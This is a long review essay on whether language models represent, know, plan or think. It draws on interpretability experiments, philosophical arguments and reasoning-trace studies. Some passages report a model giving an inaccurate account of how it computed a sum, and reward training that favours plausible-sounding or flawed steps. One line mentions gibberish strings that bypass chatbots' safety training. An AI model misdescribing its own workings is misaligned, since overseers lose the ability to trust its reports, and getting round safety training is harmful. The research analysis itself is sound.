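Coins would have made a poor test because the forecast and the belief state determine each other in that game, so a researcher who found one inside a network might only have found the other. In other sequences, different belief states can give the same forecast. Take a sequence that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random binary digit, and suppose an observer joins at an unknown point. If she sees 0 and then 1, she knows that the random digit comes next. If she sees 1 and then 0, she can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. Either way, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But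 if it is 0, the digit after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An observer who remembered only her forecast of 50 per cent couldn't tell which to expect.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a harder sequence of this type, which repeats a pattern of two random digits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The researchers fitted a simple linear formula to read these states off the network's internal activity. They then compared the distances between states in the network with the distances in theory, using R², where 1 is a perfect match. Distances between the true belief states gave an R² of 0.95, while distances between the next-digit forecasts gave only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions between states that did not affect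 the forecast for the next digit.

The experiment had limits, which Shai and colleagues acknowledge. Their sequences had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They showed that the information was present in the network but did not test whether the network used it to update its forecasts. The theory also applies less directly to transformers than to networks that carry only a running summary forward, because a transformer can look back over the whole context at every step. Someone has also set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts this same sequence perfectly without representing the belief states in this linear form. The experiment therefore shows that training tends to produce this form, but prediction does not require it.

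Later studies moved closer to ordinary language models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) connects the patterns to attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in the text. In the first experiments, a small artificial process dictated the whole language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) instead places one hidden variable in natural-looking text, and reports that the model tracks the probabilities of the variable's states.

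In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available language models without further training. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters produced by 40 artificial processes. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers could then use linear formulas to recover the belief states from the models' activity, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

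The model that Balcells and colleagues examine most closely typically forecast about as accurately as a predictor that looks only at the last four or so letters, even though its internal activity held better information than its output reflected. When the researchers replaced the belief state inside a model with an unrelated one, its forecasts got much worse, which suggests that the model uses that part of its activity. But a belief state also determines the forecast for the next letter, so disturbing that forecast alone might have caused the damage.

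Unlike these studies, Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) started from ordinary text. He searched for similar patterns in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, as it processed web pages. The correct patterns for such text aren't known in advance, so he looked for groups of internal features that jointly predict the next token better than any single feature does. Of 13 candidate groups, five passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three control groups did. Levinson also tried changing the model's output by intervening on groups, but only where he could describe clearly enough what a group tracked, which was true of just one of the five. Intervening on that group moved the output in the expected direction more often than intervening on any other group he tried, though he calls the evidence preliminary. His tentative labels suggest that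 all five groups track grammar, such as whether a passage is in the first or third person. A model that tracks grammar has inferred something beyond the next token, but it might still represent nothing about what the text describes.

### The octopus on the cable

Some critics think a system trained on text alone can never get past this point. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

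The octopus manages small talk well. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how it worked. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, and can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" This may satisfy the islander, but Bender and Koller say that she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear attacks her and she asks what she can make from some sticks to defend herself, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

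Present-day chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because a chatbot's training text contains a lot about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting about their days. Bender and Koller's main point was that the cable carries only the form of the messages, and the octopus has never been to the islands, where the word "coconut" is connected to coconuts.

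In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word forms according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Lin notes that this was one part of a wider critique, which also covered the models' size, the sources of their training text and the harms of humanlike writing. Using the phrase as a complete account of how chatbots work takes it well beyond its original scope. Bender and her colleagues also claimed that no model of the world lies behind the generated text. That claim is harder to maintain if "model of the world" includes a record of which hidden process is producing the tokens, although the evidence from natural text so far mostly concerns grammar.

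Millière and Buckner report a reply that applies to present chatbots in particular. On many philosophical theories, what an internal state represents depends on what some process selected it to do. Pure next-token prediction seems to select states only for tracking text. But in post-training, developers reward replies for accuracy, among other things, which may select states for tracking facts outside the text. Suppose we change the octopus story so that the islander sends one signal when advice from the cable works and another when it fails, and the octopus adjusts its messages accordingly for years. It still hasn't seen a coconut, but its messages about catapults now depend on how catapults behave. How far this applies to real systems depends on how developers judge accuracy, since raters who can't check a claim may reward whatever sounds right.

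### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning. Suppose Sita sees a shape in the window, takes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window," but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, although her listeners could easily have found a true reading. What she said therefore seems to depend on what she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, because any set of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using. For example, someone who says "There is something in the boot" may be speaking British or Canadian English.

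Their second premise is that language models can't have such intentions. They allow that intentions need not be explicit. A speaker intends to say that the meeting is on Wednesday if she says so because she thinks it is. But they argue that models lack even this kind of intention. Whichever kind of bat a text is about, software converts "bat" into the same number, and the network converts that number into the same initial list of values. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, without any indication of which kind of data it is processing. If such a network has any beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens.

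The point about "bat" is weak. The initial values are the same, but Millière and Buckner explain that each layer of a transformer then adjusts them according to the surrounding words, so by the later layers the values for "bat" in a text about caves can differ from those in a text about cricket. The comparison with protein data would count equally against people, since the signals in a human nerve carry no label either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe post-training as further prediction of what is most likely to follow, which doesn't fit training on rewards. The remaining question is whether, in a particular model, a state that represents Wednesday explains why the program writes "Wednesday". That is the right question on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions, and facts about training alone can't answer it.

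Their first premise has opponents too. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to something just by picking up a name from people who use it. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. The claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's, and she knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something about him. A language model also got its words from people who used them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark by that name. They say a speaker must intend to use a name as others do in order to borrow its reference.

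Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion is about what a model's sentences mean, not whether the model thinks. A dog may work out how to open a gate without being able to say anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that are, strictly speaking, meaningless. If a model produced the reminder "The meeting is on Wednesday", people who read it would still learn which day to come.

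### Arguments from causal history

The octopus and bat examples are both used to argue that a model has the wrong kind of history. Grzankowski and colleagues examine this family of arguments. Some are meant to show that a model's history makes mental explanations unnecessary, and others that it makes them impossible.

Some deflationists argue that we needn't suppose a model believes anything, because its training already explains its output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if explanations by training and by belief compete, and the one by training is better. Often such explanations don't compete. We can explain why a colleague went to the meeting on Tuesday by what she believed or by what her nerve cells did, and few people think the second explanation makes the first false. A deflationist who thinks the explanations do compete for models must either deny that humans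 have beliefs too or explain how models differ.

They concede that the explanations probably do compete in one case. Suppose an assistant program writes, "I'm so pleased we found a day that suits everyone." People often write such sentences, and a model trained on their writing would produce them whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence is poor evidence of pleasure. But if the program writes, "The meeting has moved to Wednesday," no general habit of human writers explains why it chose Wednesday for this particular thread. To explain that, we need to know what the program took from the emails, and a mental explanation is one attempt to describe it.

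The claim that a model's training history rules out mental explanations needs a theory of what minds require. Bender and colleagues deny that models understand text because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think and want by predicting their writing or by adapting to raters' preferences. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with confidence what kind of past a mind must have. This leaves open whether a model's history matters.

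Grzankowski and colleagues also complain that explanations from training predict nothing, because whatever a model writes, someone can say afterwards that it was predicting the next token. They are right about that claim on its own, but anyone who also knows what was common in the training text can make quite specific predictions.

### The marks that training leaves

*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. One of its tests used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that with a shift of 13 "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding method is the same whether the message is common or strange. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly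 when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely.

The arithmetic of the two coins suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding of the letters favours the correct, unusual word over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common word is 50 times as likely in that position in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the common word, and the model will usually get it wrong. If its decoding had favoured the correct word by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would have been 20 to 1 in favour of the correct word. A system that applied the rule reliably would hardly be affected by how common the answer was.

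This is evidence that GPT-4 had not simply learned the rule for the cipher. It does little to show that the model only repeated likely phrases, because a model doing that would almost never produce an unlikely sentence, let alone 13 per cent of them. GPT-4 did some decoding, but a bias toward likely sentences interfered with it. People make the same kind of mistake when they read bad handwriting, although a person decoding a cipher with pencil and paper would probably make fewer.

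In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model further trained to generate intermediate tokens before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text, and it used fewer intermediate tokens in those cases. Both models are now old, and their scores can't be used to estimate the error rates of current ones.

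Training on rewards doesn't completely remove such marks, because it builds on the probabilities the model learned from predicting text. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, for example, the smaller model initially produced the line too rarely to learn it.

The training objective is a good guide to where a model is likely to go wrong. Suppose a team has met on Tuesdays for years and the organiser writes to move one meeting to six o'clock on a Sunday morning. That message thread would test whether an assistant program reads what it is given or falls back on what people usually write.

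## What model internals and model failures show

Suppose the organiser does move the meeting to six o'clock on a Sunday morning, and the assistant program sends the right reminder. One correct reminder is weak evidence that the program knows when the meeting is, because many different mechanisms could have produced it. Researchers can get better evidence by recording every number a network computes, changing some of them and running the network again, which nobody can do with a colleague's brain.

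### What would justify "knows" or "plans"

To justify saying that the program knows the meeting is on Sunday, researchers would want to read the day from its internal states. They usually try this with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict one fact, such as the day, from the network's activity. If the probe predicts well, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe might also work out the day from traces of the original words, so researchers try the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

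They would also want to change the state and check whether the behaviour changes to match. If they replace Sunday with Monday inside the network and leave everything else alone, the program should write a reminder for Monday and book the room for Monday. A garbled reminder would show only that the damaged part did something, because almost any damage to a network makes its output worse.

The pattern should then hold in new cases. A state that tracks the day only in emails with one layout may reflect the layout more than the day.

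For "plans" to apply, the network also has to represent a later word or action before producing it, and changing that representation has to change the steps that lead up to it.

These criteria suit a functional account of the mind and won't persuade anyone who thinks that knowledge requires consciousness.

### A board that nobody described

An early and much-discussed experiment of this kind used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3. The lists included no rules or picture of the board, and in the main version the games consisted of random legal moves. The model learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time.

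*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses this experiment as its main example of information that a probe can read. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter of the squares.

Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity so that a disc on one square counted as the other colour. They compared the moves it now predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 mistakes per position without the alteration and about 0.1 with it. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. They also trained a network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still made almost no illegal moves in those games.

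These results support saying that the network represents the position, and a functionalist might say that it knows where the discs are. They don't support saying that it wants to win, because training on random games didn't favor good moves over bad ones. Othello is also a tiny world with exact rules, so the experiment shows that training on text can produce such representations, but not that it has done so in a chatbot. The belief-state studies found hidden information in larger models, but their evidence that the models use it is weaker.

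### Rhymes and sums

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They broke the model's activity into features (patterns that each respond to something a person can describe) and traced how the features influenced one another.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the line ended in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

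So it is fair to say that the model planned the end of the line, since it represented the last word in advance and the earlier words depended on it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so "Claude plans its rhymes" is too general. The result also doesn't show that the model can plan anything longer than a line of verse. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are among the clearer ones.

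When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features approximated the answer, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the approximate range is 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from its volume number.

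When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This was not the mechanism they found. It is the method taught in schools, and the training text must contain many descriptions of it. The experiment supports saying that the model calculated the sum, but counts against saying that it knows how it did so. These abilities are separate in people too, since many can keep their balance on a bicycle but can't explain how. The experiment did not test whether text that a model writes before its answer reflects how it reaches that answer.

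### Unspoken steps

In July 2026 another Anthropic team reported something more general. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, converts the activity at any layer of the network into a ranking of words:

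lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of numbers at one position in one layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token. The function "norm" rescales the numbers. J is a table of how much a tiny change in h would change the last layer, at the same position or later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. A word therefore ranks high if activity like h generally makes the model more likely to produce it, there or later in the text. Without the averaging, the lens would also pick up words that happened to follow in one text.

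The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains its name. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider". The researchers swapped the components of the model's activity that represented "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the unspoken step made the predicted new answer the most likely one in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. This might have happened because the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model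 identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

In another test, the larger Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. These results are good support for saying that a model solved a problem in steps, in Dewey's sense, even if it wrote none of them down.

Beyond a chain of steps, functionalists want one state to contribute to several different outputs. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked a model for the capital, language and continent of France and made the same swap, from France to China, each time. The model answered all three questions for China. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model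 represents small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked how to say "hello" in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same for the eight passages they tried.

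If a colleague came to believe that the passage was in French, we would expect her to continue it in French. The model seems to hold information about the language in more than one place, and the swap changed only the version it uses to answer questions. "The model believes the passage is in Spanish" is therefore a good description of how it answers questions but not of how it continues the text.

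A similar division appeared in how a model handles line length. To break lines at a regular width, a model has to keep track of the number of characters, and it did so without any numbers appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

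Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest lens patterns at each position. Scores on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed. Accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero when they did this across enough layers, and summaries and translations became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Anthropic told the public that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", a very broad description of these mixed test scores.

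None of this shows that the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Suppressing the patterns made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it also flattened its descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter from a friend they hadn't heard from in years. The patterns evidently help the model write about experience in general, so their effect on its self-descriptions doesn't show that those descriptions reported something real.

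### Outside checks

Anthropic invited several researchers to comment, and their replies are collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, also worked with two junior researchers to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download.

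Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and reports that his team reproduced the core findings but not all of the individual ones. Swapping the word the model was about to report had only a weak effect, and the experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which he says could be due to mistakes in his team's version or to the weaker model they used.

For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer worked better in Qwen than swapping the step, which leaves room for another explanation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general "Frenchness" to the idea of a capital city and get Paris in a single step, without first settling on France. Nanda thinks the timing in Claude counts against this explanation, and he suspects that his own questions were too easy. For now, the evidence that models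 take unspoken steps is good for Claude but much less clear for Qwen.

The word "workspace" comes from a theory that people become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Two of the theory's main developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, see numerous parallels in Claude. They compare the model that answered "French" and carried on in Spanish to people seeing a visual illusion, which can change what they report seeing without changing how they move their hands. They also compare the mistaken explanation of the sum to people's often fictitious accounts of their own thinking. But they point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and that its activity passes through the layers once per token, whereas the brain sustains its activity in loops.

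Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, think the case that Claude has a workspace is inconclusive. In the original theory, the workspace connects separate modules that each do a sophisticated job, and nobody has shown that Claude contains such modules.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he complains that the research has had no peer review and calls the method an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he thinks Gurnee and colleagues dropped most of the requirements for a workspace and kept only those that go naturally with being able to report something.

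That is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't refute the experiments, because some of them could easily have failed. The lens picks out a pattern for "ant" because that pattern makes the model more likely to say "ant". That definition doesn't guarantee that inserting the pattern will make the model say "6". So one can accept that a model worked through an unspoken step and still reject the words "workspace" and "conscious".

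### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein use five conditions from philosophical theories of representation to interpret experiments like these. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, they must affect what the system does, and the system must combine them in recognisable patterns of reasoning. Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. A process of selection must also have produced them, and training may serve as that process in models, as evolution does in animals. The philosophers who proposed these conditions disagree about which ones matter, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, and conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world.

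Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that the models have beliefs and desires, which on nearly every theory also require stable dispositions to act. Suppose an assistant program picks the day that suits most people when the request is polite, and the first free day when the request is curt. It may represent everyone's diary perfectly in both cases, but it is hard to say what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive, because games require plans of many moves, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

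The rhyme experiment doesn't settle this either. A model that steers a line towards "rabbit" has a target for a few words, which is far less than a lasting goal that explains its behaviour across many conversations.

Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, but they claim that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, cannot reveal a model's mental states. This fits their reliance on conversations with chatbots as evidence.

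Their claim is partly right. A pattern in a network can't be identified as a belief by inspection alone. Researchers who call a state a belief have already decided what beliefs do, and they learned that from people's behaviour, not from looking inside anything. If the internal evidence conflicted with everything a system said and did over many years, most of us would probably doubt our reading of that evidence.

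But we often can't tell from conversation alone whether a program that agrees with a user about Thursday has the wrong day or is only being agreeable. A researcher who can read and change the relevant state has a way to find out. Another weakness of conversation as evidence is that a chatbot's improved performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect, as Freire and colleagues observe. We can't learn from internal evidence what "belief" means, but once we have an account of its meaning, that evidence can help us decide whether the word applies.

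### What a failure counts against

Sceptics often argue from models' mistakes. They say that a system that can really do something doesn't fail when someone changes an irrelevant detail. In an arithmetic problem that researchers at Apple published in 2024, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models of the time subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Sceptics conclude that these models didn't understand the problem and were only copying the usual form of a solution.

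Cappelen and Dever think such arguments commit what they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy, the mistake of taking poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who notice that we can't recall what happened 742 days ago and decide that we can't have minds.

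The aliens would be wrong, but failures are still some evidence. Cappelen and Dever themselves treat a correct answer as a sign of knowledge. By the rules of probability, if a correct answer makes it more likely that a system knows something, an incorrect one must make it less likely. The effect may be small, and it bears mainly on the ability that the task requires. The mistake about the kiwis is some evidence that a model didn't understand the question, but very poor evidence that it has no beliefs.

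Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows about a language, from performance, what the person produces, which can be affected by tiredness, distraction or limited memory. A fluent speaker who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar. To apply this distinction to a model, we need to know what interfered with its performance. Otherwise, any failure could be excused as a performance error.

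We do know why many chatbots said in 2024 that "strawberry" contained two r's. Software typically splits the word into tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the network receives a number for each. These numbers don't show which letters the tokens contain, so the task is a little like counting the r's in a word one has only ever heard. If we type the word with spaces between the letters, each letter becomes a separate token, and a model that then counts correctly must already have been able to count.

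This reply doesn't fully excuse the failure. Many of the same chatbots could spell "strawberry" when asked, so they had the information and didn't use it to answer the question. A person who was unsure would probably have spelled the word out first. A model may therefore show an ability on one request but not on another that calls for it. In the experiment on line length, by contrast, Claude used its count when a question required it.

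### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known argument from failure in recent years comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They used puzzles they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

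"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models that generate intermediate tokens before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared some of them with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did about as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the intermediate tokens helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was around eight to ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

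Two further findings seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models produced fewer intermediate tokens, although they had plenty of their token budget left. And when the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained errors, but two of its objections still deserve an answer.

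One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens, which accounts for the failures on the largest puzzles but not for the collapse at ten disks. The researchers asked for every move and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about 10 tokens to write, a full list for 13 disks takes almost 82,000, so no model could have passed. A list for ten disks takes only about 10,000, roughly a sixth of the limit.

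The other objection is decisive, but only for some cases of the river puzzle. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers included such cases and counted them as failures.

Even a collapse to zero doesn't show that an ability suddenly disappears. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time. The chance of a perfect solution is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

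- 5 disks, 31 moves: about 73 per cent
- 7 disks, 127 moves: about 28 per cent
- 10 disks, 1,023 moves: about 1 in 29,000

A steady error rate of one move in a hundred produces what looks like a sudden drop in the success rate as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got about 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake. People writing out all 1,023 moves without a physical tower would make mistakes too, though many would notice them and go back.

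The river puzzle doesn't fit this explanation. With three pairs, it has a solution in 11 moves, but the same model usually went wrong after about four. The researchers suggested that this version of the puzzle is rare on the web, so the model had seen few examples of it. If so, its success with the Tower of Hanoi was partly due to familiarity, like GPT-4's success in decoding common sentences.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported that they wrote correct ones. This shows that they could express the general method, but not that they could have worked it out themselves, since programs for this puzzle appear in many textbooks. The Apple experiment mostly measured whether models could carry out the method reliably, which is a different ability from knowing it.

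Later results support some parts of the original finding but not others. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) removed the impossible river puzzles and found that a model could then solve versions with more than 100 pairs. The model still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it could work in stages. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow instructions by giving them all the facts and the full plan for keeping a running total. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, far more than most of the other models tested.

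In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software requested only one move per call to the model and repeated the call until one answer was far enough ahead in a vote. The system made no mistakes. So the failures at eight or ten disks don't show that such models can't apply the rule for a single move. But the software tracked the position between moves and checked the answers against each other, so the model didn't solve the puzzle alone.

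## Whether the tokens written before an answer are thoughts

Before an assistant program sends a reminder, it may generate text that isn't part of the reminder, such as "The first email says Tuesday. Wait, the last one moves it to Wednesday." If a colleague muttered this, we would say she was thinking aloud. Researchers call all of these intermediate tokens together a trace.

Calling a trace "thinking" can involve three different claims:

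- Generating the tokens helps the model reach its answer.
- The tokens, read as ordinary English, describe how the model reaches its answer.
- What the model does when it generates them deserves the name "thinking".

Evidence that the tokens written before an answer improve it doesn't by itself show that they mean what they seem to mean. Humming may help someone do sums, for example, even though the tune doesn't describe the calculation.

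### How models learn to write traces

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to go step by step. Developers then began to train models on traces from human annotators, search programs or other models. The best-known recent method is the one the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1. As Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, the model makes several attempts at a problem, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A program checks the answers but nothing checks the traces, and training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable.

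Suppose a model makes three attempts at 17 × 6. In the first, it correctly adds 60 and 42 to get 102. In the second, it writes that 10 × 6 is 50 and 7 × 6 is 52, and the two mistakes cancel to give 102. In the third, it calculates correctly but miscopies the result as 120. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3. If the procedure scores each attempt by its distance from the average, the scores are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training reinforces the false statement that 10 × 6 is 50 as strongly as the correct steps in the first attempt.

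Mistakes rarely cancel out, though. If correct steps lead to the right answer 95 times in 100 and careless ones only 5 times, training will reinforce the correct steps far more often. So rewarding answers can favour sound traces, but only where the answer depends on what the trace contains. Rewarding answers also doesn't keep traces readable. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek used additional training to reduce this.

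Users of commercial chatbots seldom see these tokens, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead. Kambhampati and colleagues are arguing about the raw traces.

### What the critics claim

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve answers but deny that anyone can rely on what the tokens seem to mean. When the tokens do make sense, they say, that may be only because the training data contained similar explanations, not because the model performs the computations the tokens describe. They recommend deciding whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself.

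They also suggest another way to think about traces, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some additional text A such that

P(right answer | T and A) > P(right answer | T)

Training would then teach the model to find a suitable A for each task. The text in A need not make sense to people, since researchers have found strings of gibberish that bypass chatbots' safety training. But the inequality also holds if A is a correct worked solution, so this account is compatible with traces that can be read literally, and experiments are needed to choose between the possibilities.

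### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search method called A\* so that they could check traces line by line. A\* scores each cell it reaches by adding two numbers: the steps from the start, and the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 7 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns and 4 rows away, scores 7 + (3 + 4) = 14. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The trace records each cell that A\* reaches or explores, with both numbers.

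Valmeekam and colleagues trained a transformer with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and the correct path. It found a correct path for 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7 per cent of the traces before those paths were entirely valid. A similar model, trained on fewer mazes, did much worse on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data. It solved 16.2 per cent of the hardest group, and only 51.8 per cent of the traces before those correct paths were valid. The researchers conclude that a valid trace is not a reliable sign of a correct answer, because if it were, every correct path would follow a valid trace.

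That standard is very strict, because small errors add up, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. A trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 entries. If a model got each entry right 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 45 per cent of such traces would be entirely valid, so a model could follow A\* almost perfectly and still produce figures like these.

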